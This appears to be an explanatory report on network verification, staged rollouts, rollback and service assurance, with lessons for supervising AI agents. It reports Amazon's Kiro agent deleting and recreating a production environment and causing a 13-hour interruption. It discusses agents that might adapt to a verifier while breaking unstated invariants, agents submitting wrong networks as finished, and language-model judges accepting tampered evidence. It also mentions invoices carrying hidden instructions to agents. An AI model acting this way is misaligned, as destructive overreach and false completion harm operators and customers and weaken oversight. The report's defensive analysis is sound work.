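Stating an invariant precisely is hard. Brown and colleagues note that "set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts" could mean that every host in A reaches every host in B, that some host in A reaches all of B, or that at least one host in A reaches at least one in B. A requirement can also fail for reasons that don't matter. If a computer should be able to reach a service, a verifier may report that packets with a forged sender address do not get through, even though the network should drop them. By default,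 Batfish now checks only plausible packets, and it shows a packet that succeeds next to one that fails. These limits remove false alarms, but the check no longer covers the packets they exclude.

The model may also differ from the vendor's software. Brown and colleagues found that most errors came from behaviour that vendors had not documented. For instance, a configuration may apply an undefined policy to incoming routes, and the manual does not say whether the router then accepts or rejects them. Differences between software versions rarely caused trouble, though the team had expected them to. The Batfish team builds small test networks with real router software, includes deliberate departures from the recommended settings, and compares the results with the model every day. This has made errors much less common, though it can't guarantee that the model is right. VeriFlow avoids some of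 the problem by reading the forwarding rules instead of predicting them from configuration.

Finally, the checking tool can be faulty. In Facebook's 2021 outage, a bug in an audit tool let through a command it should have stopped. Batfish has two separate engines for analysing forwarding, one that calculates with sets of packets and one that follows a single packet. The team checks each engine's results against the other, which has exposed mistakes in the handling of several complex features. But both engines start from the same forwarding tables, so comparing them can't reveal an error in those tables.

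A verifier can stop a bad change only if it checks the change first. Brown and colleagues report that most organisations outside the largest cloud companies still prepare changes by hand, and the exact change may not exist until an engineer types it into the router. Changes made outside the normal process are also common. Many operators therefore run Batfish regularly on the configuration already in use, which finds errors late but catches them however they were introduced. Engineers often leave old errors in place because a repair might cause a new fault, but they are more willing to fix new ones immediately.

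### Predicting an effect and permitting an action

The tools above mostly check where packets can go and reveal little about delay or congestion. VeriFlow's model leaves out the size of the routers' buffers. To predict performance, operators can simulate the network or run a copy of it. *Microsoft Runs a Simulation of the Entire Azure Network to Prevent Outages* (Branscombe, 2017) reports that Microsoft built a virtual copy called CrystalNet because the network was too large to duplicate physically for testing. A digital twin can start from the network's present state, but its predictions apply only to the traffic and failures it is given, whereas the hospital calculation covers every possible header.

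Belter and Głąbowski separate prediction from permission, and a simple example shows why. Suppose two links connect a pair of cities, and at 02:00 a controller proposes switching one off to save power. The twin predicts that the other link will run at 60% of its capacity, which is an acceptable load. The decision to allow the change also depends on facts outside the simulation, such as a contract that promises a customer two working links. And if another controller moves a large backup transfer onto the remaining link at 02:04, an approval given at 02:00 can no longer be relied on, even though the prediction was correct when the twin made it.

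Belter and Głąbowski propose storing each approval together with its assumptions. In this case, the assumptions might be that both links are up, that the remaining link has enough spare capacity, and that no maintenance will start before morning. Software would monitor these conditions and recheck the approval when one changes. The check has to be quick, since some controllers in mobile networks act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Listing the assumptions behind a language model's decision is also hard, because nobody can read them directly from the model. They suggest reconstructing them from known constraints, the information the model had when it decided, and its observed behaviour, but leave open whether such a list would be complete. They have yet to test the proposal experimentally.

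Approvals for AI agents have an analogous problem. A user may approve an agent's request to delete a folder of old drafts, and a colleague may save new work there before the agent deletes it. If the approval records the folder's contents as well as its name, software can check for changes just before the deletion and request approval again if it finds any.

### How much of an agent's work software can check in advance

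Verification works the same way whether an agent or a person proposes a router configuration, because the calculation depends only on the settings. Zhang and colleagues recommend an architecture in which language models may draft changes, but verifiers, permission checks and controllers outside the model determine what runs.

However, relying on a verifier can influence which changes are proposed. Brown and colleagues met an engineer who avoided a common routing design partly because Batfish took longer to analyse it. An agent that keeps revising its configuration until the verifier accepts it might adapt to the check even more closely, satisfying every stated invariant while breaking one that nobody wrote down. This is an analogy with how engineers behaved and would need testing with agents.

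Most other actions can't be described as compactly and formally as packet forwarding. The effect of a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) that deletes everything in a folder whose name is stored in a variable depends on the variable's current value, on links from that folder to others, and on the agent's permissions. Software could look all of these up. But a shell command can also start another program, and computer scientists have proved that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. The effect of a message depends on its reader, and a click on a web page may run code on a stranger's computer. Nobody can write down a function for actions like these, as header space analysis requires for each network device.

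The nearest equivalent is to check each tool call before it runs, including the tool's name and the values the agent passes to it. For example, when the agent calls the delete tool with a path outside the project folder, a rule might block the call and ask the user. This rule has the same event-condition-action structure as older network policy rules. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) cites two systems of this kind. AgentSpec enforces policies on tool-using agents while they run, and SEAgent applies mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets permissions instead of the agent.

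Their own system, EvidenceNet, includes such a check for agents that configure routers. Each agent may act on only one part of the network, which in the prototype is a single router. A program called a wrapper checks which router each proposed action would affect and whether the action reads or changes settings, then passes on only what the agent is allowed to do. If an agent labels a command as a read when it would change settings, the wrapper rejects it. The wrapper bases its decision on the command itself, so a persuasive explanation from the agent has no effect.

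A second language model could review actions instead, and it might catch problems that no rule describes, but one of the EvidenceNet experiments suggests caution. The researchers took six sets of correct evidence about finished network tasks and made 24 altered versions, each with one visible defect, such as an out-of-date snapshot or an observation that a later one contradicted. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24. A simple program with fixed rules rejected all 24 and accepted the six correct sets. The researchers had written those rules for the four kinds of defect in the test, so the program's perfect score is little evidence of how it would handle others. The models also reviewed evidence collected after a change, so the result may not hold for checks made before one. Still, it supports writing a rule wherever someone can define the defect precisely.

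Rules on tool calls cover much less than a network proof does. EvidenceNet's prototype does not detect changes that bypass the wrapper, just as Batfish can't check a command that an engineer types straight into a router. The wrapper's permission check also doesn't assess consequences, so an agent that is allowed to change a router can still send it a setting that cuts off a hospital. The operator could add a verifier behind the wrapper for router settings, but usually no comparable verifier exists for an email or a web form.

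Checking each action separately can also miss harmful sequences. One rule may allow an agent to read the customer list, and another may allow it to send email. The agent can then use both permissions to send the list to an outsider. In the three-router hospital, the filter and the test route were also each valid on their own. The verifier found the leak because it combined the functions of all the devices along the path. A system for agents would at least have to track where data from the customer list goes, which is harder because a language model can paraphrase the data on the way.

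Operators could instead make the agent's actions simpler to check, much as Microsoft's verification relies on the regular design of its datacentres. Suppose an agent that handles complaints has no browser or shell, only a refund tool that accepts an order number and an amount. The tool keeps a running total for each order and refuses any refund that would take the total above the purchase price. An engineer can then prove that no sequence of calls refunds more than the customer paid. The case for this design rests on analogy and on reasoning about the tool, not on an experiment with agents. A drawback is that the agent can't help a customer who needs something other than a refund until someone builds another tool.

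## Releasing changes in stages and undoing them

Because advance checks can't catch every faulty change, operators try a change on a small part of the network first, watch what happens and make sure they can undo it. This limits the harm from errors nobody predicted, so it might also help with AI agents.

### The life of a change

Suppose an operator wants to install new software on 1,000 routers. An engineer writes a plan that lists each step, how to tell whether it worked and how to reverse it. A colleague reviews the plan, and someone then rates the risk. Low-risk work can go ahead, but high-risk work might first need a laboratory test and a senior manager's approval. The work takes place in a maintenance window, a period agreed in advance when traffic is light. Engineers may first drain a router, which means moving its traffic onto other equipment.

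The software goes first to a trial group of routers, often called a canary. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google might update the switches that connect racks of servers. Google would start with 0.1% of the switches in a small data-centre network, move to larger fractions, and repeat the process in a larger data centre before updating the rest. Engineers watch each trial for a few days to a week, so the whole release can take several weeks.

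To judge a trial, engineers need a control group of routers that nobody has touched. If packet loss doubles overnight on ten trial routers but not on ten control routers, the new software looks faulty. If it doubles on both, the cause is probably something else, such as extra traffic during a popular football match. The comparison is only useful if both groups carry similar traffic on similar equipment.

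Small trials often miss rare faults. If the new software crashes one router in 500 on any given day, a week-long trial on ten routers has about an 87% chance of showing no crash. On all 1,000 routers, the same fault would cause about two crashes a day. Operators therefore need to keep watching as the release widens, and to be able to return the routers to their earlier software or settings (called rollback) even at a late stage.

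### Limiting how much changes and how fast

The harm from a bad change depends on how many routers receive it before anyone notices. If software updates ten routers a minute and a fault takes half an hour to show up in the measurements, 300 routers will have the fault by then. Limiting updates to ten routers at once doesn't help much, because the next ten follow immediately. With an hour's wait after every ten, the fault would reach only ten routers, but updating a network of 1,000 would take about four days. A common compromise is to make each batch larger than the last, for example 10 routers, then 50, then 200, then the remaining 740. With an hour between batches, this takes a little over three hours, though a fault that appears only in the last batch will affect 740 routers.

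Google enforces such limits in a layer of software between its automation and its data-centre networks. Other programs can change the network only by sending requests through this layer (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024, *CAPA*). One possible policy requires 15 minutes between operations on each of the four groups of routers that link a data centre to the outside, and caps the number of data centres affected at once. The layer also blocks requests to drain more equipment if too little capacity would remain. Unplanned hardware failures use up the same allowance, so a broken link can delay planned work.

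These limits contained the effects of an error in the network's intended state. A bug in Google's modelling software changed the recorded design of every data-centre network. Other software compared the design with the real networks, found differences everywhere and started a huge number of operations to remove them. The layer let only a few through, on equipment that carried no traffic, and the growing backlog set off an alarm.

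A slow release can still cause an outage if the measurements miss the damage. In another Google incident, a faulty configuration spread traffic evenly over links of unequal speed. Packet loss stayed normal until the configuration had reached enough of the network to overload the slower links. Comparing how full the links were with those in a control group might have revealed the problem while packet loss was still normal.

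Limits also delay useful work. Google's data-centre networks each need a hardware repair about every 35 minutes on average, so doing one operation at a time across the company would be impractical. Even so, such operations caused 73% fewer serious incidents in 2022 than in 2018, adjusted for network size, and the total duration of those incidents was 82% lower. Liu and colleagues can't prove that the new layer caused the improvement, since customers would not accept an experiment that removed it from some networks. But the layer was Google's main investment in reliability during that time.

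### How often changes cause outages

Govindan and colleagues studied 103 reports that Google engineers wrote after serious network failures over two years. In nearly 70 cases, someone was carrying out planned work on the part of the network that failed. The work was not always the cause, and Google wrote reports only on failures of a kind it had not seen before, so we can infer little from this figure about how risky a typical change is. Liu and colleagues report that management operations have caused at least 58% of outages in Google's data-centre networks since 2018.

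*Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) summarises 188 significant incidents that European national regulators reported to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It measures harm in user hours, the number of people affected multiplied by the hours they lost.

| Cause in 2024 | Incidents | User hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty software change or update | 29 | 524 million |
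| Cable cut | 41 | 331 million |
| Flood | 8 | 318 million |
| Software bug | 23 | 142 million |

Faulty changes accounted for about 15% of incidents but 30% of the 1,743 million user hours lost (the report's summary gives a slightly lower figure of 515 million hours lost to faulty changes). An incident can have several causes, so the rows may overlap. A faulty change led to about 18 million lost user hours on average, compared with 8 million for a cable cut, probably because a cable serves one area and a software change can reach a whole country. The totals vary a lot from year to year. In 2023, faulty changes led to 2,731 million lost user hours, about 70% of that year's total.

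Changes cause many of the largest outages, but not most outages overall. Romania's regulator attributed 798 of 861 incidents in 2024 to external causes such as power cuts and severed cables, according to Mobile Europe's *Romania's telcos are fixing faults faster*. External causes also dominated in Portugal in 2025, according to Lisboeta News' *Anacom reports a 6% increase in security incidents in 2025, reaching 87* (2026).

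*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024), a notice from the FCC, the US telecom regulator, names missing peer or management review as a factor in recent outages, though it gives no comparable figures. It followed AT&T's nationwide outage that February, in which a change had skipped peer review. The notice recommends laboratory tests, a written plan for undoing changes, and tests before and after a complex change.

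### Risk ratings and the Rogers outage

The procedure depends on the risk rating, which can be wrong from the start or go out of date. Govindan and colleagues describe power-supply work that switched off 30% of a data-centre network's switches at a time. Engineers expected to lose about 30% of capacity and considered the work safe, but lost more than 50%. In another case, which lasted five days, failures in other cities sent extra traffic through the equipment engineers were working on. Govindan and colleagues recommend reassessing the risk at every step.

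In 2022, Rogers, one of Canada's largest operators, was upgrading its core network in seven phases. It revised the risk rating between phases, but on poor evidence. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecom regulator, Rogers first rated the work as high risk. Its algorithm lowered the rating after earlier successes, first to medium and then, for the sixth phase, to low. A low rating meant no laboratory test, extra scrutiny or approval from higher up.

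In the sixth phase, at 4:43 on the morning of 8 July, staff tidying up the configuration deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which connect the access network to the core. The filter had kept the internet's full list of routes out of the protocol that routers use inside Rogers's own network. Without it, those routes flooded into the core routers, which ran out of memory and processing power and began to fail within two minutes. Mobile and fixed services shared the same core, so more than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not call 911. Service returned gradually and was back by about 7:00 the next morning.

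The earlier successes would have been good evidence if each phase had repeated the same operation on more routers, but deleting this filter was a different operation that could fail in a different way. According to Xona Partners, the industry normally treats changes to how routes pass between these protocols as high risk and tests them in a laboratory.

Trying the deletion on one router first might not have contained the fault, because routers pass such routes on to one another. A cap on the number of routes a core router accepts could have prevented the failure, but Rogers had not set one. It has since added one and replaced the algorithm.

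Undoing the change took so long mainly because nobody knew which change to undo. Rogers had made several in the same maintenance window, and technicians at first concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, instead of the distribution routers that were flooding them. Staff had also lost remote access to the equipment and its error logs, and they took about 14 hours to identify the cause. If engineers had made one change and waited before making the next, they would have had only one recent change to check.

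Many routers can also undo a change automatically unless the engineer confirms it within a set time. This helps when a change cuts off the engineer's own access to the router. Rogers had not switched this feature on, although Xona Partners consider it unclear whether it would have worked for the distribution routers in this case.

### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

Google did release its code in stages, but this did not reveal the fault. Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check customers' requests against policies, including usage quotas. In a report quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Google says it added new code to this program and released it region by region. The release showed no problem because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and no such policy existed yet.

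At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, because quotas apply globally. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, ran the new code for the first time and crashed. It restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google had treated the code as a risky change and the policy as routine data, but the policy determined which code would run. A staged release of either the policy or the new feature would have limited the fault to one region. Releasing the feature in stages would have required a flag, a switch that lets engineers install code everywhere and turn it on in one place at a time. According to Google's report, reproduced on the status page of its customer Ventrata, a flag would have exposed the fault in staging, before it reached customers.

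Engineers found the cause within about ten minutes. According to the timeline from ilert, which sells incident-management software, at 11:30 they deployed a switch to turn off the faulty part, and this restored most services. Govindan and colleagues call such a switch a "big red button" and report that Google builds one into every new network technology and keeps the old method available. Using the switch is usually faster than reinstalling old software.

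One large region, us-central1, took longer. When the many copies of Service Control there restarted, they all requested data from the same database at once and overloaded it. BestHub, a technical site, explains that they lacked randomized exponential backoff, which makes each program wait longer after every failed attempt and randomly varies the wait so that the attempts spread out. According to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), the incident lasted almost seven and a half hours, although the faulty code had been off in most places since the first hour.

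### When rollback fails

Rolling back a change works only if the old version is still compatible with the rest of the system. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which some switches missed a configuration update, later received new software that could not read their old settings, and crashed. This happened during an upgrade, but rolling back the settings but not the software would create the same mismatch. The risk grows the longer a change has been live, because more things come to depend on it.

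Rollback also can't recover deleted data. If the last backup ran at midnight and someone deletes a database at three in the afternoon, restoring the backup loses 15 hours of work. Liu and colleagues add that a failure may block access to the system that needs the rollback. Google's automatic rollback covers only drains that are still in progress, and people have to decide how to reverse anything later.

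Finally, a repaired system may fail again when all its users reconnect at once. Suppose 10 million phones lose their connection and each tries to register every ten seconds. If the network receives a million requests a second but can handle only 5,000, almost every attempt fails and the phones keep trying. If the operator admits 5,000 phones a second and holds back the rest, all of them can register in about 33 minutes. Rogers had learned this from an outage in 2021 and limited registrations during its recovery in 2022. Xona Partners credits that limit for a smoother recovery.

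### Undoing what an AI agent has done

An agent's actions vary much more in how far anyone can reverse them than changes to a router's settings do.

| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file under version control | Restore the earlier version | Results of programs that used the edited file |
| Change a customer's record | Write back the old value | Decisions that staff made using the wrong value |
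| Delete a server | Rebuild it from stored settings and a backup | Downtime, and data newer than the backup |
| Pay an invoice | Ask for the money back | The loss, if the recipient refuses |
| Send a confidential email | Not possible | The recipient knows the contents |

Tasks usually combine several of these actions, so undoing one step may leave the rest inconsistent. Databases solve a similar problem with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Govindan and colleagues suggest something similar for networks, after an operation reconfigured all but two switches in a group and caused packet loss. For an agent, software would have to save the earlier state before each step, somewhere the agent can't alter it. Before restoring a value, the software would have to check that nobody else had changed it in the meantime. It could hold emails and payments in a queue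 until the other steps had succeeded.

Other programs also need to be kept from acting on unfinished changes. At Google, a program updated the locations of some switches by deleting their records and adding them back. Between the two steps, a second program detected that the records were missing and shut down many switches that were in use. The update would have done no harm if the second program had read only the final result. This incident involved ordinary software, so it applies to AI agents by analogy, but agents also delete and recreate things.

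An incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025 did involve an agent. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment the system ran in, causing a 13-hour interruption.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one region. It said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which serve customers.

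The two accounts are compatible. Excessive access explains why the agent could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. A careful engineer with the same access would probably have looked for a smaller repair first. Amazon's explanation is more useful for supervision, because a company can restrict access without knowing how an agent will reason. The incident is direct evidence that an agent with too much access can cause an outage. It is weaker evidence for peer review, since Amazon introduced that afterwards.

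After a badly written pattern drained hundreds of devices instead of two, Google began to require two lists from separate sources for large operations, one of devices to drain and one of devices to leave alone. If the lists conflict, the software won't proceed. A similar rule for agents could require checking a proposed deletion against a list of systems that must stay, kept by someone else, so that nobody would need to judge whether the agent's reasons were good.

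### Releasing an agent's permissions in stages

A company can release permissions in stages, as it does with software. Suppose an agent answers billing complaints. At first it only drafts refunds, and staff issue them. Then it may issue refunds of up to £20 for a randomly chosen 1% of customers, while staff handle a similar group. The company compares complaints, costs and corrected mistakes in the two groups before it includes more customers or raises the limit. A separate cap of 50 refunds an hour means that an error unnoticed for eight hours can cost at most £8,000.

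The case for this design rests on analogy, and the outages above suggest how it could go wrong. A thousand correct refunds are little evidence that the agent can safely close accounts, just as five successful phases at Rogers were little evidence that the sixth would succeed. Each new kind of action therefore needs its own rating and trial. Replacing the underlying model should probably restart the trials too, since the earlier results came from the old model.

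A trial on ordinary customers may also never produce the input that makes the agent fail, as with the unused code at Google. Testers can add unusual cases, such as an invoice that contains hidden instructions to the agent. The company has to include the agent's written instructions and shared reference documents in the staged release, even if they look like mere data. If every copy of the agent reads the same document, one bad edit can change the behaviour of all of them at once.

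## Measuring whether the network does what was asked

Monitoring a trial release helps only if the measurements would show a fault. The same is true of assurance after a full rollout, because routers can accept every command and report no errors while the service that depends on them fails.

### Comparing the intended state with the observed state

Suppose the operator runs the game service for London users on servers in London. The confirmed intent contains a service-level objective, a measurable target for a service. On weekdays from 17:00 to 22:00, 99% of packets must make the round trip between phone and server in under 10 milliseconds. The operator could check this with a probe that acts like a phone and sends one test packet a second. That makes 18,000 packets an evening, of which 180 may be late. Players will hardly notice if the late packets are scattered over the evening, but if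 they all come in a row, the game is unplayable for three minutes even though the operator has met its objective.

The probe shows whether the objective is met, but not why. To find out why, software compares the intended state with the observed state at several points. It can check that each router's configuration contains the rule giving game packets priority, that the router's counters show packets matching the rule, and that those packets leave on time. A router can pass one check and fail the next. For example, if the game company moves its servers to new addresses, every router still has the intended rule, but the rule no longer matches any packets.

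*Service Assurance for Intent-Based Networking Architecture* (Claise, Quilbeuf and colleagues, RFC 9417) warns that applying a configuration doesn't show that the service works. It recommends that devices stream their telemetry where possible, with software polling them at intervals only as a fallback. Software that polls every five minutes can easily miss a 20-second fault.

The engineer then needs the result in the terms of the original request. A report such as "On Tuesday, 1.6% of game packets took longer than 10 milliseconds, mostly near two masts in Croydon" shows whether players noticed and where to look. "Queue 3 on router 17 dropped 0.4% of packets" wouldn't show whether players noticed, even if it were accurate.

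### Noticing drift before it becomes a failure

Intent drift, as in the hospitals' traffic, is hard to spot because often no single change breaks anything. The simplest detector raises an alarm when one measurement crosses a limit, which may happen only shortly before the service fails. Another method treats all the current measurements as the coordinates of a point and calculates its distance from the target. This can catch several small deviations at once, but only after they have occurred. Clustering software can detect unusual patterns without examples of past failures, but harmless new traffic can also look unusual.

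Hossain and Aljoby (2026), in *LEAD-Drift*, train a small neural network to predict failures instead. They label each minute of past data 1 if a failure followed within a set time, and 0 otherwise. The network learns to produce a risk score, s, from measurements such as processor load and response quality. To stop brief spikes from causing alarms, the software smooths the score:

S(now) = ⅓ × s(now) + ⅔ × S(one minute ago)

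An alarm sounds when S passes a threshold. On simulated data for one service, the system detected every failure an average of 53.6 minutes ahead and raised 0.81 false alarms a day. But the simulation contained about one failure a day. If a real service failed once a month, the same rate would mean about 24 false alarms for each failure, and engineers might start to ignore the alarms.

Faults can also affect the assurance system itself. *Untangling Co-Drift* (Hossain and Aljoby, 2026) points out that telemetry, the software that analyses it and the interface that sends commands to the network are also services and may share computers. If the analysis software runs short of processing power, unread measurements pile up and commands take longer to go out. All three services then appear to be failing, although only one has a fault, and the operator's information about everything else goes out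 of date.

### Breaking a service into parts

A measurement can show that a service is failing without showing which of the hundreds of components underneath is responsible. Claise and colleagues propose an assurance graph, a map of what each service depends on. Their example is a tunnel, a private connection between two routers. The tunnel depends on a tunnel interface at each end and on packets being able to travel between the routers. Each tunnel interface depends on a physical port, which depends on its router. The packets depend on the ports and the routing protocol to get from one router to the other.

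Software gives each part a health score from 0 (broken) to 100 (working as expected). Any score below 100 must come with a symptom that explains it, such as "interface has high error rate". A score of −1 means the software couldn't calculate a score, perhaps because a measurement never arrived. This matters because a monitoring screen with no alarms could mean either that all is well or that the measurements have stopped.

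Claise and colleagues leave open exactly how to combine scores. One simple rule gives each part the lowest score among the things it depends on. If a dirty optical connector reduces one port's score to 60, the tunnel interface above it and the tunnel itself also drop to 60, and the symptom travels up with the score. Engineers can mark a dependency as informational so that only the symptom travels up. Backups need a different rule, because under this one a tunnel with two possible paths would score 0 when one path failed, even though traffic still got through.

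Engineers can also read the graph upwards. A router that supports 40 services appears in the graph only once, so when it fails, the software can list all 40 and the operator can decide which customers to help first. During planned work, engineers can flag a part as under maintenance, which silences other symptoms from that part and from whatever depends on it. The flag prevents many needless alarms, but it could hide a real fault that the work causes.

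Loops in the graph are another problem. One engineer may record that a port depends on its cable, and another that the cable depends on its port. The software then can't calculate either score, because each requires the other. Claise and colleagues suggest leaving a new service unmonitored until someone has removed the loop, or grouping the parts in the loop under a single new node.

### Why an accepted command does not prove a result

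Agents that configure networks face the same gap between settings and results. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on 480 tasks in emulated networks, which run real router software on ordinary computers. The agents could run diagnostic commands before submitting their work, and hidden tests then checked how the network behaved. In one run, an agent replaced the link addresses specified in the task with its own scheme. The configuration was reasonable in itself, but it failed the tests because it didn't follow the task.

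DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model, passed every test on 85% of tasks when it worked without extended reasoning. About 4% of the networks it submitted as finished were wrong, compared with 83% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning. The DeepSeek models spent more than half of their actions on checks, while Qwen3-8B spent far more of its effort changing settings. Checking may not have caused the better results, since the DeepSeek models also knew more about networks.

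The problem grows when several agents share a task. Operators may let each agent control only part of the network, which limits the blast radius (the share of the system that one wrong action can harm). But each agent sees only its own part. One agent's router may accept a command while the router at the other end ignores it, or a new route may never reach a distant city. A later change may also undo the result. Declaring the task finished too early can do damage, because the next step may be to move customers' traffic or remove the old path.

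### EvidenceNet's rule for accepting a task as finished

EvidenceNet, whose wrappers restrict which routers an agent may configure, also takes this decision away from the agents. Zhang and colleagues begin with a completion contract, a list of the observations needed to establish the result. For each observation, it gives the router to query, the exact command to run, what counts as success and how recent the response must be.

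After the agents make their changes, a program called the evidence broker collects the answers through the wrappers. It stores each one as a record with the router's name, the command, the full output, the time and a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the output). Agents can't create or edit these records. The full set for one decision is called a dossier.

Each record also carries the network's epoch, a counter that goes up by one whenever a configuration command succeeds through the wrappers. If the counter has moved since the broker collected a record, that record is stale and the broker must collect it again. This is stricter than necessary, because a change in one city may have no effect on a link in another. But working out which observations a change could affect requires tracking all of its indirect effects. (A safety check that had gone out of date also contributed to a large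 AWS outage in October 2025.)

Suppose the task is to make two routers, R1 and R2, neighbours in Open Shortest Path First (OSPF), a protocol that routers use to share routes within one operator's network. The contract needs an observation from each end, since one router's answer can mislead. By default, an OSPF router on an ordinary link waits 40 seconds after its last greeting from a neighbour before dropping it, so R1 may still list R2 as connected when R2 has already failed. With two observations, the rule for accepting the task is:

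A = C ∧ X ∧ V ∧ (B₁ ∧ F₁ ∧ Q₁ ∧ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ∧ F₂ ∧ Q₂ ∧ S₂)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so one false term blocks acceptance. Suppose all eight of the agents' configuration commands have succeeded, which puts the epoch at 8.

| Term | Requirement | For R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| C | The dossier covers every observation in the contract | It has a usable record from each router, and the language model has assessed both |
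| X | Any relationships that the contract sets between records hold | Both records concern the same link |
| V | A language model recommends accepting the task | It does |
| B | The record matches its request, router, command and hash | Record 1 came from R1 and record 2 from R2 |
| F | The record is current | Both carry epoch 8 |
| Q | The output meets the success condition | R1 lists R2 as a full neighbour, and R2 lists R1 |
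| S | The language model finds that the record supports the result | It does for both |

If R2 does not list R1, Q₂ is false and the gate rejects the task, however confident the agents are. If someone then corrects R2 with one more command, the epoch becomes 9, which makes F₁ and F₂ false, so the broker has to query both routers again. The language model can block acceptance, but it can't override a failed check.

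### What the EvidenceNet experiments found

Zhang and colleagues built their prototype on *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026), a test environment where agents had solved basic configuration tasks but struggled with expert ones. They recorded the commands from 45 agent runs and replayed them on fresh copies of the network. A separate evaluator, which the agents could not use, found that 32 of the resulting networks worked and 13 did not.

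EvidenceNet agreed with the evaluator all 45 times. A judge that saw only the commands and the routers' immediate replies rejected all 45, including the 32 successes. Rejecting them was reasonable because those records can't establish the outcome, but a system that never accepts a task as finished is useless. The comparison shows the value of collecting observations after the change, but not whether EvidenceNet's particular rules are useful, because the judge had no such observations.

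The perfect agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers chose both the contract's conditions and the evaluator's, and the runs covered only three tasks. A gate that wrongly accepts one failure in five would still reject all 13 about 5% of the time.

A second experiment tested the checks on source and freshness. The researchers replayed one successful run from each of the three tasks three times under each of five conditions, which gave nine dossiers per condition.

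| Evidence in the dossier | Network working? | Accepted by a judge that reads only the content | Accepted by EvidenceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Yes | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| From the wrong router | Yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Replaced with another record | Yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected before a later fault | No | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected after the fault | No | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The content-only judge accepted all 27 dossiers with wrong-source, replaced or stale evidence. In 18 of those cases the network worked, so the judge was right by luck. In the nine stale cases the network had failed, and the judge accepted an accurate description of its earlier state. Reading the evidence more carefully would not have helped, because the text contained no error.

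In this experiment, EvidenceNet made the same decisions with or without the language model inside the gate. In the test with 24 altered sets of evidence, the gate's fixed rules did not cover the planted defects, so only the two models could have caught them, and both accepted all 24 sets. Each model gave the same answers all three times it was asked.

A failed check can also guide a repair. The researchers introduced three faults, each on one router, and tested each fault three times, allowing one round of repair. All nine runs ended with a working network, but the agents sent commands to all three routers every time when only one needed repair.

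The study used six small tasks, small language models, and one version of one brand of router software. The design also assumes that its orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agents and the checks, is trustworthy and uncompromised. The broker queries routers one after another, so the first answer may be out of date by the time the last arrives. If the contract omits a requirement, a network that doesn't meet it can still pass the checks.

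### When a trusted measurement is wrong

EvidenceNet assumes that routers may have the wrong settings but do not give false readings. On 8 July 2026, a false reading from a trusted time server disrupted much of the mobile network of Telstra, an Australian operator. The server sent the time to other equipment using the Network Time Protocol (NTP).

NTP ranks servers by how many steps they are from a reference clock, such as an atomic clock or a GPS receiver. A server connected directly to the reference is at stratum 1, a server that gets its time from that one is at stratum 2, and so on. Equipment generally uses servers at lower strata, but it also compares several sources and is more likely to use those that agree.

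Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), which Telstra commissioned, traces the failure to a 2020 upgrade. Before then, Australia's national measurement institute supplied the time to one layer of Telstra's servers, which passed it to a second layer. The upgrade let a server take the time from any other server it could find, including those it was supposed to supply.

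In October 2025, the Melbourne server kept losing its time source and fell to stratum 5. It was getting its time from a server below it, so the clocks formed a loop. Staff noticed the odd stratum but didn't open a ticket. As a workaround, they connected a GPS card, which raised the server to stratum 1, the same as the national institute's clocks.

GPS satellites broadcast a week number that returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years, and the receiver has to work out which cycle it is in. Telstra's card lacked the update it needed to do this correctly. When technicians replaced the server's chassis and switched it on at 2:50 a.m., the card restarted with a date in November 2006.

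Other servers accepted the date and passed it on. Because they also checked the time against one another, most of them were soon set to 2006, and much of the network's equipment adopted the time that most servers gave. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* explains that security certificates then became invalid and phones could not register. According to Critical Comms' *Telstra outage sparks call for enforceable reliability standards*, the fault affected about 45% of calls at its peak. Michael West Media's *Lack of oversight, expertise drove major Telstra outage* reports that more than 600 emergency calls failed and that the investigation found another eight, from which Telstra identified no adverse outcomes. Most customers on monthly contracts had service again by 12:12 that afternoon, but some problems lasted until 11 July.

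Agreement between clocks is good evidence only if they go wrong independently. If each of five independent clocks has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 1 in 100,000. If four of them copy the fifth, that chance rises to 1 in 100. Telstra's servers seemed independent but were copying one another. An assurance graph that included the clocks would have shown this as a circular dependency.

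The operator also lacked the basic elements of assurance. Technology Audit Partners found no record, outside the time servers themselves, of how they were supposed to be configured, so nobody could compare the intended state with the observed one. Telstra had put the chassis replacement in its highest risk class, yet nobody checked afterwards that the server gave the correct time. The server's alarms did not appear in the standard monitoring tools, and the few people who looked at them did so only during business hours. The fault became widely visible at 4:20, an hour and a half after it began, when other equipment produced a large number of alarms.

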